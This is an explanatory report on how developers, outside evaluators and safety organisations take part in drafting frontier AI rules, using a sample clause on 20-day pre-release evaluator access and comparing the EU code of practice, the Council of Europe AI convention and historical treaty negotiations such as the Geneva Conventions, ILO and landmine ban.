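# How non-state experts take part in drafting frontier AI standards and rules

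## Who writes AI rules, and what a right to submit text means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called developers. Legislatures, ministries, standards bodies and the developers themselves are now writing rules for these models on matters such as testing before release, reporting accidents and protecting against theft.

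Much of the knowledge needed to write such rules is held outside government. Industry insiders say that even the US federal testing centre is short of expertise and money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The United Kingdom has built more capacity of its own. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its AI Security Institute describes its evaluation team, which has been working since November 2023, as one of the largest in the world. But even a large team depends on what developers provide. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

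Governments therefore turn to non-state organisations, which are bodies that are neither governments nor made up of governments, such as companies, audit firms, charities and professional associations. Some of these organisations only read drafts, while others write them. A drafting right is a right, set out in law or rules of procedure, to submit proposed wording to the body that makes the rule.

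### A sample clause

Suppose an organisation wants the following rule: a developer must give a qualified outside evaluator access to a new model at least 20 working days before release. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. This hypothetical clause makes the routes comparable, since the same words can go to a treaty conference, a standards committee or a national ministry.

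The sample clause closely resembles part of a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers may follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers that sign to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluators need adequate time, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods. The sample clause turns that example into a fixed minimum and drops the exceptions.

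The clause leaves several terms undefined. "Qualified" could mean having a doctorate, a track record or a security clearance; the EU code's criteria are expertise in the risk at issue, skill in testing, proper information security and a promise to protect confidential material. "New model" may or may not include a minor update. "Access" is even harder to define. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading the replies), grey-box access (access to some of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (access to all of them, with the ability to retrain the model). Evaluators with black-box and white-box access may reach different conclusions about the same model, but either kind of access would satisfy the sample clause.

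### Kinds of rule text and how binding they are

What the clause would demand of a developer depends on the kind of text it ends up in.

| Kind of text | Who adopts it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments, by signature and ratification | Binds the states that join; usually reaches developers through national law |
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone within its scope; agencies and courts enforce it |
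| Regulation | A ministry or agency, using a power that a statute grants | Binds like a statute, within the limits of that power |
| Code of practice | Experts and industry draft it; a public authority may approve it | Voluntary, but can serve as proof of compliance with a statute |
| Technical standard | A standards body, usually by consensus among its members | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
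| Private rulebook | An industry body | Binds members by contract, with penalties such as fines or expulsion |

The EU AI Act is formally a Regulation, which causes some confusion because it functions as a statute. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it, and it binds companies directly.

Lawyers call statutes and regulations hard law, and standards, codes and principles soft law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report that Google's charitable arm paid for, uses this division but also shows how soft law can become binding. A legislature can make a technical standard compulsory by naming it in a statute, which is known as incorporation by reference. In the EU, an AI system that meets the relevant harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the Act's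 requirements. The report describes China's domestic AI standards as mandatory, although China labels many of its standards as recommended. A committee of engineers that adopted the sample clause as a standard might therefore be writing law, even though no legislature had debated the 20 days.

The EU code of practice is also voluntary only in a qualified sense. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may decline to sign, or may sign and withdraw at any time. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A developer that signs can expect the Commission to focus on whether it follows the code. This difference makes the code's wording important even to companies that dislike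 it.

Private rulebooks bind firms through membership. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a membership body modeled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to press reports summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Statements of principle rank below all the texts in the table. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement described as "morally binding", which President Trump and the heads of leading AI firms signed in September 2026 (Austin, 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). If the sample clause appeared in the accord, a developer that ignored it would probably suffer little more than embarrassment.

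### Three groups of experts

Developers have the training data, their own test results and the details of the safeguards, and they can estimate what a duty would cost. They see less of the harm that arises later, in a particular use of a model that another firm has built into its product. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU Act, identifies this gap.

Developers want the rules to protect their secrets, make only modest demands on their staff and leave them in control of release dates. Charnock and colleagues describe the concerns behind these demands. An evaluator with deep access could leak design details or ways around the safeguards, and one that works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Long evaluations also tie up employees and can delay a launch. The same researchers think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled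 interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, as other industries do. Developers also disagree with each other about regulation. OpenAI has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination, ETV Bharat reported.

Outside evaluators know what a test can and cannot find under given conditions. Without access before release, they must test the commercial product, whose safeguards and usage limits can hide what the underlying model can do. Time matters as much as access, because evaluators have to design, repair and rerun tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, they often get days rather than weeks. They therefore want rules that give them access, information, time and freedom from interference. Those that charge for their work also have a commercial interest,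 since making outside evaluation compulsory enlarges their market. An evaluator that checks a developer against set criteria is usually called an auditor.

Safety organisations are non-profits that work to reduce harm from AI and do not sell frontier models. Much of their knowledge comes from comparing developers. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares how eight developers, three of them Chinese, use outside testing before release, with the EU code as a reference point. A single company would struggle to make such a comparison, and few would trust it if it did. Safety organisations generally want duties that apply to every developer and results that the public can read. However, they often have to work from what companies choose to publish, and they depend on donors, who have their own views.

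The groups overlap. METR, for example, which measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete, is both a non-profit and an outside evaluator.

Each group would likely edit the sample clause differently. A developer would ask for an exception for minor updates, a shorter period and a confidentiality duty. An evaluator would replace "access" with a list of what the developer must hand over. A safety organisation would probably keep the 20 days and add that the evaluator may publish its findings. These edits all draw on real expertise, but they also serve the interests of the groups proposing them. A government without testing experience will struggle to tell how much of a proposal reflects expertise and how much reflects self-interest.

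### The scale of participation rights

The scale below lists ways of taking part in rule-making, roughly from weak to strong, using the sample clause as the proposal.

1. Seeing documents: the organisation may read agendas and drafts, and so learns whether outside evaluation is under discussion at all.
2. Attending: it may sit in the meeting. In a treaty negotiation a participant without a vote has the title of observer.
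3. Speaking: it may argue aloud for outside evaluation, usually when the chair allows.
4. Commenting: it may send written remarks on a draft that already exists.
5. Submitting wording: it may send in the sample clause as its own proposed text.
6. Having it tabled: the body must put the clause before the people who decide, and may not simply file it.
7. Getting a reasoned answer: the body must explain why it accepted, changed or refused the clause.
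8. Holding the pen: the organisation writes and revises the working text itself. The person or group in this position is the penholder.
9. Voting: it has a share in the decision to adopt the clause or reject it.
10. Appealing: it may challenge the outcome before someone else, for instance because the body broke its own procedure.

The steps do not always come in this order, and an organisation can hold one without those beneath it. For example, a penholder may have no vote, and a company that never attended a meeting may still be able to challenge a regulation in court. The drafting right begins at step 5, but that step alone is worth little, because a body can fully respect the right by receiving the sample clause and never discussing it. Tabling and a reasoned answer make the submission hard to ignore.

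Commenting and submitting wording are adjacent on the scale, but the difference between them is easy to underrate, as the history of the EU code illustrates. The first draft, from November 2024, already required outside testing, in a provision that began "Signatories will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Removing the requirement was later discussed, but the final version kept it mandatory, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). By then the duty had gained its exceptions and its detailed criteria for who counts as qualified.

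Because the first draft included outside testing, opponents had to argue for removing it. Had the draft omitted it, supporters would have had to ask the drafters to add a costly duty to a text that others were already negotiating. Commenters can still win important changes to the details, including exceptions that leave a duty with little effect, but they work on a text whose structure, definitions and omissions someone else chose. One case cannot prove that the early wording saved the requirement, since the drafters may have had their own reasons for keeping outside testing. A comment is also worth more than a submission when the body must answer comments but has no duty to read submissions.

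### Rights and invitations

An organisation with a right to submit text can point to the provision that grants it, and can complain if the body refuses to accept a submission. When organisations take part by invitation, the body chooses whom to invite and can change the terms.

Participation in the international AI summits has been by invitation. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the series from Bletchley Park in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026. The Indian government went further than earlier hosts by setting up working groups and putting civil society sessions on the main programme. Yet the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and civil society could not attend on the day of the Prime Minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were present. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues have a stake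 in this, because their own organisations work to widen such participation and ran an event at the summit. Still, the exclusion they describe is a matter of fact, and no rule existed under which anyone could have contested it.

An invitation can also have a legal basis. Article 56 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite developers to help draw up codes of practice, and allows civil society, academics and other experts to support the work. In the summer of 2024 the Commission asked interested parties to submit an application form before 25 August and also ran a consultation open to all stakeholders. The Act did not entitle any particular safety organisation to take part in the drafting, let alone to have its wording formally put forward for discussion.

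Invited participants can have a strong influence on a text without any right to contribute to it. In September 2026 King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland, and ten principles on AI followed in December. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them, and that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) records that the discussions were confidential, and the principles do not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. The foundation had no formal standing, and the companies that negotiated the text had no right to take part. An organisation with a statutory right to comment on a ministry's draft may never have as much influence over the wording. But without such a right,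 those who were not at Dumfries House had no way to insist on being heard.

For every route the sample clause might take, it therefore matters who may propose it, who must answer it and who decides. At the AI summits, a safety organisation could raise the clause on a panel, but nobody had to answer it, and the governments decided. Hickok and colleagues found no defined path from such contributions to the final declaration and no permanent secretariat to receive them.

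## Admission to treaty negotiations

States usually set written rules on who may attend treaty negotiations and what attendees may do there, and they reserve the negotiating for themselves. An organisation needs a status or accreditation to attend, but even then it may not be admitted to the meeting where states change the text.

### Consultative status at the United Nations

Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main body for economic and social questions, to make "suitable arrangements for consultation" with non-governmental organisations, but gives those organisations no right to be consulted. The Council set out the arrangements in Resolution 1996/31, *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996). Under the resolution, the UN's specialised agencies and states outside the Council can participate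 without a vote, while non-governmental organisations can only be consulted. The resolution establishes three classes of consultative status for these organisations.

| Class | Who qualifies | Attendance | Written statements | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Large, broadly representative organisations active in most of the Council's fields | Public meetings, as observers | Circulated in full up to 2,000 words | May propose items |
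| Special | Organisations with expertise in a few of those fields | Public meetings, as observers | Up to 500 words to the Council, 1,500 to its commissions | No right to propose |
| Roster | Organisations that can make occasional, useful contributions | Meetings within their field | Same limits as special status, but only by invitation | No right to propose |

An AI safety organisation would most likely apply for special status. A 500-word statement has room for the 20-word sample clause and a page of reasons. The UN secretariat would circulate the statement to the Council's members, who would not have to discuss it. General status helps only a little more, because an organisation that wants its own item on a commission's agenda must notify the Secretary-General 63 days before the session, submit its documents 49 days before, and win a two-thirds vote.

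The entry conditions suit some experts better than others. An applicant needs a democratically adopted constitution and must answer to its members. Its money should come mainly from members or national affiliates, or the applicant has to explain why it does not. A professional association can meet these conditions easily. A safety organisation with a few large donors would have to explain its funding, and a developer would normally have to rely on a trade association.

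A committee of states examines the applications and makes recommendations to the Council. An applicant must have existed for two years, and the committee considers only applications that arrived by 1 June of the preceding year. Even if nobody objected, a safety organisation founded in September 2025 could apply only from September 2027, in time for the June 2028 deadline, and would have its first hearing in 2029. A state that wants further delay can keep asking the applicant questions, because the committee tends to postpone a decision until it has the answers. The resolution does not provide for this tactic, but it does not limit the number of questions. Applicants have the right to respond to objections before the committee decides.

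### Accreditation to a conference

Organisations that already have consultative status can, as a rule, attend the UN conferences they choose. Others apply to the conference secretariat and submit their constitution, accounts, sources of funding and a list of board members with their nationalities. Governments then have 14 days to comment, and the applicant may reply. The secretariat makes a recommendation, and the states on the preparatory committee should decide within 24 hours of taking it up. If they miss that deadline, the applicant receives interim accreditation. A government that opposes an applicant therefore has to persuade other governments to reject it.

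Many UN processes use a stricter method, accreditation on a no-objection basis. The secretariat or the chair circulates a list of applicants, and a single state can keep an applicant out by objecting in time. Some processes don't require the objecting state to give a reason. A government could therefore block an organisation that has criticised its use of facial recognition from a negotiation about something else. States adopt this method when they set the rules for a particular negotiation; it is not in Resolution 1996/31. They often apply it only to organisations without consultative status, which is one reason to apply for that status despite the slow process described above.

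Under paragraph 50 of the resolution, active participation by accredited organisations, "while welcome, does not entail a negotiating role". They may make short speeches if the chair allows it and the meeting consents. They may also submit written presentations, but the UN issues these as official documents only if its rules of procedure allow it. On the scale of participation rights, accredited organisations can submit wording but cannot have it tabled. States can agree to grant more than this, and in a few negotiations they have let outsiders take part in the drafting.

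### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The main test of these arrangements for AI took place outside the UN, at the Council of Europe, which negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI between 2022 and March 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The treaty is a framework convention, so it sets general duties and leaves the details to the states that join.

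In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on interviews with participants, Hoxtell (2025) counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry in the treaty negotiations. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, as did human rights groups such as AlgorithmWatch. Admitting a new observer required the consensus of all member states, so any one state could block it, as under a no-objection rule. Hoxtell thinks this probably reduced participation. However, the candidates that reached a hearing did well. The negotiating committee admitted two organisations in September 2022 and four in January 2023, among them the European consumer organisation BEUC.

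These observers sat in the plenary, the full meeting of the committee, but a separate group drafted the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting Report* (2023), the committee decided in September 2022 to set up a drafting group made up only of potential parties to the treaty, which in practice meant states and the EU. *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the excluded observers, points out that governments from outside the Council of Europe could therefore help write the text although they had no vote in the committee.

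CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of International NGOs wrote to the chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, to protest and to ask for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to observe without speaking. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting Report* (2023) shows that four member states spoke in favour of closer observation in January 2023. The committee still upheld its earlier decision.

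### Who closed the drafting group, and why

Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States proposed the closure to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee had never formally decided the matter, and that the secretariat had recorded the proposal as a decision in the minutes because it wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

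The minutes partly contradict this account. They record a formal decision and attribute the preference for a smaller drafting group to "some Delegations", without naming any country. But they are weak evidence on the disputed point. They are dated 13 January 2023, the last day of the meeting at which the committee adopted them with amendments, and the dispute had already begun by then. The claim of an American role therefore rests on anonymous sources, though it fits Washington's known interests. Responsibility for keeping the group closed is easier to establish, because only member states could vote and they had a clear opportunity to reopen the question in January 2023.

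Officials told Hoxtell that the talks were closed mainly so that a small group could work faster and governments could speak more frankly, after leaks had complicated the negotiations. Schneider told the observers that they had already contributed to the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021, and that openness did not require every discussion to be open to everyone. Speed is a poor argument against the observers' fallback request, because silent observers would hardly have slowed the drafting, but the risk of leaks is a better one. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) argued that the decision to close the talks conflicted with the committee's own terms of reference, and Hoxtell reaches a similar view.

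### What observers could still do

The committee accepted a procedure that Schneider proposed in January 2023, with a plenary before and after each drafting meeting. Observers could send comments and "concrete text proposals" to the drafting group. Within a few days of its meeting, they would receive the new draft with reasons for the changes, and they could respond in writing and at the next plenary. Formally, the chance to submit wording and learn why the text had changed was more than most UN conferences offer observers, but the drafting group did not have to answer each proposal.

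The procedure worked less well in practice. Hoxtell's interviewees described short deadlines and confidential documents, which the observers could not show to their members for advice. Civil society groups often had to repeat written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments noticed them.

Government officials nevertheless told Hoxtell that civil society groups had changed their positions and some of the wording, especially in the Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the treaty. Hoxtell credits the groups with helping to secure the duty to assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the chair's first draft already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment in September 2022, so the groups may have protected or strengthened the duty, but they did not introduce it during these negotiations.

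### The clause on private companies

The most contested question was whether the treaty would bind states to regulate companies as well as public authorities. The drafts show how the answer changed:

- **January 2023.** The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors".
- **July 2023.** The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still made no distinction between the two, but this was the chair's own proposal and the committee had not yet discussed it.
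- **December 2023.** The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed three options. Option A kept the broad scope. Option B applied the treaty in full to public bodies and asked states only to take "appropriate steps" on companies. Option C combined a broad scope with a duty to deal with companies' risks progressively.
- **Final text.** States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, under Article 3 of the convention as the Council of Europe published it. For other companies, each state must address the risks but may choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures. It has to declare its choice when it joins.

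The result was close to what the United States wanted. Hoxtell found that it had insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, and that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported it. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that these governments and Israel threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies. Civil society groups instead called for equal coverage of the public and private sectors in *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, an open letter that ARTICLE 19 published.

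The evidence does not establish that the clause became weaker because civil society was excluded. Some delegations had already argued for a focus on the public sector in September 2022, in a plenary that observers attended. The European Commission was in the drafting group, negotiated for 27 states and opposed the American position, yet it could not preserve the broad scope. A few non-governmental organisations without votes would probably have done no better against a threat not to sign.

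Closed drafting made it harder to find out who wanted what. The December draft lists its options without naming their sponsors, so a campaigner in Madrid or Prague could not tell from the text whether their government had proposed the weaker wording. Public pressure might have changed some positions if people had known who proposed each option, but nobody can now test that.

Companies had no seat in the drafting group either, but this did them little harm. Hoxtell reports that they said relatively little in the negotiations because they expected the treaty to give them few new duties. US firms did not expect it to regulate them directly, and firms operating in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Companies' attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. A developer can stay away without losing much when influential governments already hold a position that suits it, but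 a safety organisation is less likely to have that advantage.

The concession may also have achieved less than its supporters hoped. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI through Resolution 79/325. Neither negotiates treaties, but both give outside experts a way to take part in UN discussions.

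The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call for nominations, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. A researcher at a developer or a safety organisation can therefore join without the employer gaining a seat.

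Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. This matters because many leading researchers in the field work for developers, own shares in them or receive their grants. Disclosure makes these ties visible to readers of the Panel's work but does not remove them. The Panel reviews existing research and produces an annual report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. A member could present evidence on how long a proper evaluation takes, but a draft rule would not belong in the report.

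Governments and other stakeholders exchange views at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the co-chairs, who represent governments, summarise the discussion. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. An organisation can use the Dialogue to look for allies, but the meeting does not adopt binding text to which it could propose amendments.

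### The sample clause in a treaty negotiation

A safety organisation with observer status at the Council of Europe could have sent the sample clause to the drafting group as a text proposal and defended it in the plenary. The July 2023 draft had a suitable provision, which called on states to require, "if appropriate", testing of a system before its first use. The organisation could have proposed adding that a qualified outside evaluator must carry out the test and have access for at least 20 working days.

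A government in the drafting group would then have had to take up the proposal. The negotiators would probably have cut the fixed period first, since they wanted general principles that many countries could accept. The rest would have conflicted with the compromise on private companies, which leaves each state to decide whether developers must follow the treaty's obligations. The organisation could perhaps have hoped for no more than a sentence in the Explanatory Report supporting outside testing. That sentence would not bind developers, although courts can consult the report when interpreting the treaty.

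At a UN conference, an accredited organisation could circulate the clause in writing, but the clause would enter the negotiations only if a government proposed it as its own. That government could shorten or drop the 20-day period before other delegations saw the text.

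## How outside drafts became treaty text

Non-state organisations have written parts of several treaties, and sometimes the whole first draft. Some were trusted by governments, some represented an industry that stood to gain, and others had a seat in the drafting group, a right to submit papers or a vote. Governments almost always decided the final text. The exception is the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers also vote.

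### The Red Cross drafts of the Geneva Conventions

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private association under Swiss law, prepared the drafts.

Governments had asked for some of this work. In 1929 a diplomatic conference recommended studying how to protect civilians in enemy hands, and in 1934 the ICRC presented a draft to the International Conference of the Red Cross in Tokyo. This conference brings together the ICRC, the national Red Cross societies and the states that have joined the Geneva Conventions, so governments can debate a draft there before they negotiate it. Switzerland scheduled the negotiations for early 1940, but the Second World War prevented them (Policinski, *The Geneva Conventions at 75*, 2024).

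The second attempt took three years:

1. In July 1946 the national Red Cross societies discussed the conventions in Geneva, and government experts did the same in April 1947.
2. In August 1948 the International Conference met in Stockholm, amended the drafts, endorsed them and called on governments to adopt them.
3. In October 1948 the ICRC sent the Stockholm drafts to governments, and in February 1949 it added comments and further proposals.
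4. In April 1949 Switzerland opened the diplomatic conference, which used the Stockholm drafts as its starting point and adopted the four conventions on 12 August.

The ICRC controlled the text for most of this period. In 1947 the Danish and Greek Red Cross societies each proposed a different convention on civilians, with more emphasis on food for people under occupation. The ICRC received both proposals to work into its own draft, and neither went forward separately.

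The ICRC's expertise is easiest to see in its February 1949 comments, *Revised and New Draft Conventions for the Protection of War Victims* (1949). Many correct small errors, but some fill gaps. For example, the drafts did not require a captor to tell the home country which doctors and chaplains it was holding. The comments also contain four new articles on punishing violations, which the ICRC had drafted in December 1948 with outside lawyers, including the Dutch judge Mouton. These articles reached governments late, and the ICRC had no vote at the diplomatic conference. The Dutch delegation, which included Mouton, proposed them as its own amendment. The conference eventually agreed on different wording, which obliges states to prosecute the gravest breaches.

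States made the biggest changes to rules for the kinds of war they expected to fight. Early plans would have applied the rules to many kinds of conflict, including civil wars. The final conventions deal with civil wars in one short article, which delegates in 1949 called a "Convention in miniature", according to the commentary *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016). The conventions also did little to protect civilians from bombing. Van Dijk's *Preparing for War* (2022) shows that the United States disliked any discussion of bombing because limits on air power might have weakened it in the Cold War. The ICRC tried again with draft rules in 1957, but governments ignored them. States adopted rules on bombing in 1977, after the ICRC had presented two more drafts.

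The ICRC also dropped ideas before governments could reject them. Holocaust survivors wanted the conventions to cover people persecuted by their own state, such as German Jews. Van Dijk found that the ICRC removed this proposal from its priorities and obstructed attempts to restore it, because it feared losing the great powers' support. For the same reason, the ICRC considered giving up the separate convention on civilians at various points.

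Accounts differ on how much the preparation achieved. Policinski, a legal adviser at the ICRC, credits it with allowing four treaties to be negotiated in less than four months. Van Dijk writes that the conference could have collapsed several times and that the British delegation seriously considered leaving. Both accounts are plausible, because the drafts gave delegates a complete text to work on, but delegates still had to settle who would give up which weapons or powers.

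### Commercial drafts on arbitration and aircraft

Companies have drafted treaties from which they expected to benefit. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, has run a court of arbitration since 1923. Firms from different countries often agree to have private arbitrators, rather than a court, settle their disputes. The arbitrators' decision, or award, is of little use if the loser keeps its money in a country whose courts won't enforce it. Under a 1927 treaty, the winner had to prove that the award was final in the country where the arbitration took place, which in practice could mean going to court in two countries.

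In 1953 the ICC wrote a new convention and submitted it to the UN Economic and Social Council, where it held the highest class of consultative status. The Council gave the matter to a committee of eight governments, which produced a more cautious draft in 1955. The ICC had wanted a special category of international awards based on the parties' agreement rather than on any country's law. The committee rejected this idea and kept much of the burden of proof on the winning party.

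At the 1958 New York conference, a Dutch proposal moved the text back towards the ICC's aims. The New York Convention removes the need for two court procedures and makes the losing party prove a reason to refuse enforcement. Courts can still refuse on grounds of public policy. The ICC lost its central legal concept but achieved most of its practical purpose. More than 170 states have joined the convention.

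The aircraft industry was involved even earlier in the drafting of the treaty that states signed in Cape Town in 2001. Airlines usually borrow to buy aircraft, and lenders want to be able to recover an aircraft wherever it is if the airline stops paying. In 1994 UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works on private law, asked the industry to organise its contribution. The industry formed the Aviation Working Group, which Airbus and Boeing co-chair and which includes leasing companies and banks. The group helped to write the first draft of the aircraft protocol, the part of the treaty with the detailed rules. UNIDROIT and the UN's civil aviation agency then took the draft to governments.

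Lenders cared most about insolvency. The protocol has a rule, modelled on US bankruptcy law, requiring an insolvent airline to remedy its defaults within a fixed waiting period or hand over the aircraft. States kept this rule but let each state choose it, a weaker version or neither when joining. Choosing the strong version can reduce borrowing costs for a country's airlines, because export credit agencies offer a discount to airlines from states that make the qualifying declarations.

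In both cases the drafters wanted enforceable rights for business, and governments expected their economies to gain from easier trade or cheaper finance. The costs fell on people with less reason to organise, such as an insolvent airline's other creditors. The drafters' commercial interest was well known, but it influenced which problems the treaties were meant to solve.

### Seats in the disability drafting group

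Disability organisations got seats in the group that drafted the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities. Observers in the Council of Europe's AI negotiations later asked for seats in the drafting group there and didn't get them. The UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider the disability convention in December 2001 and invited disability organisations to contribute. *Civil Society Participation* (2025), by the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA), points out that the invitation included organisations without consultative status.

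In January 2004 a working group met for two weeks to prepare a draft. Its members were 27 states, 12 non-governmental organisations and one national human rights institution, a public body that monitors human rights independently of the government. The 13 outside organisations could propose wording and argue against governments' wording in person. The group aimed to decide by agreement rather than by vote, and recorded disagreements in footnotes.

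The committee then negotiated from the working group's text, and only states could make decisions. States added an international committee of experts to monitor compliance, which the working group had left largely open. They kept a provision that mattered greatly to the disability movement, which requires governments to consult disability organisations closely when making laws and policies that affect disabled people. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2006.

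A few drafting seats can matter more than many observer places at a conference. According to ABILA, 236 organisations sent about 450 people to the 1998 Rome conference that created the International Criminal Court. These organisations were part of a coalition of some 800 that worked on the treaty in detail, but they attended as observers.

ABILA has drafted rules on participation for the planned UN convention on crimes against humanity. The rules would let approved organisations speak when the chair allows and submit written statements that all delegates receive. A state could still object to an applicant but would have to give detailed written reasons. In June 2025, 40 states and the EU proposed that states have a similar duty in UN talks on cybersecurity. Neither proposal would give outsiders a share in the drafting, which disability organisations had in 2004.

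### Papers at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, gives outsiders a continuing role. Dozens of shipping associations, technical bodies and environmental groups have consultative status, which lets them submit papers on items already on the agenda. The secretariat circulates these papers to every government as meeting documents. These groups can also present their papers in the meeting, but they can't vote.

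Under the working methods of the IMO's main committees, a non-governmental organisation is expected to find at least one member state to co-sponsor a proposal for new work. An environmental group can therefore submit amendments in its own name to a rule under discussion, but it needs a government's help to put a new rule on the agenda.

The ban on heavy fuel oil in the Arctic shows how the two stages fit together. The fuel is cheap, but spills are very hard to clean up in icy water. Environmental groups had campaigned for a ban for years, but it was Canada, the United States and several European governments that asked the IMO to take up the subject in 2017. Governments then proposed the ban, and environmental groups submitted papers in support.

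The IMO adopted the ban in 2021, and it took effect in July 2024. But ships with protected fuel tanks are exempt until July 2029, and Arctic coastal states may exempt ships that fly their flag and sail in their waters until then. The environmental groups opposed these exceptions. They could submit papers setting out their objections to governments, but unlike the coastal states that wanted more time, they could not vote.

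### Votes at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which adopts treaties on working conditions, goes further than any of these bodies by giving employers' and workers' delegates a vote. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference. Each delegate votes individually, and a new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

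If every delegate from the 187 member states votes for or against a convention, there are 187 × 4 = 748 votes, and the convention needs a two-thirds majority of 499 to pass. Governments have 187 × 2 = 374 of those votes, so even if they all agree, they need at least 125 more from employers or workers. Employers and workers together also have 374 votes, so they would need at least 125 from government delegates.

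No single non-state group can block a convention by voting against it in a full conference, because that takes 250 votes and employers have 187. But real conferences are smaller, and abstentions can have more effect than votes against, because a vote is void if fewer than half of the delegates attending vote for or against.

In 2005 a convention on work in the fishing industry failed under this rule. Most employers' delegates abstained, and the vote was 288 in favour and 8 against, with 139 abstentions. The 296 votes for and against were one short of the required 297. The ILO brought the subject back in 2007 and adopted a convention by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions. The 2007 convention lets states with weak institutions phase in some of the duties.

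Votes at the International Labour Organization (ILO) also matter because employers and workers take part throughout the drafting. Both groups sit on the governing body that sets the agenda. The ILO's secretariat writes a draft after consulting them and governments. A conference committee, in which governments, employers and workers have equal voting weight, then revises the draft, usually over two years. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it, but every member state must bring it before its legislature or other competent authority, normally within a year.

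### The landmine campaign

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had none of these rights when six non-governmental organisations founded it in 1992. Governments were then discussing mines in a UN forum that worked by consensus, so any state could block a ban. The campaign therefore looked for states that wanted one.

In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the draft, and states negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, where the campaign attended as an observer. A two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no single opponent could stop it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

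Three leaders of the campaign later called this a "government-civil society partnership" in a book that ABILA cites. The campaign influenced the text because governments that shared its aim had the power to propose and adopt the treaty. A formal drafting right would have helped less in a forum where one hostile state could block the outcome. The drawback of avoiding that forum was that the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty, although it still led many other countries to destroy their stockpiles.

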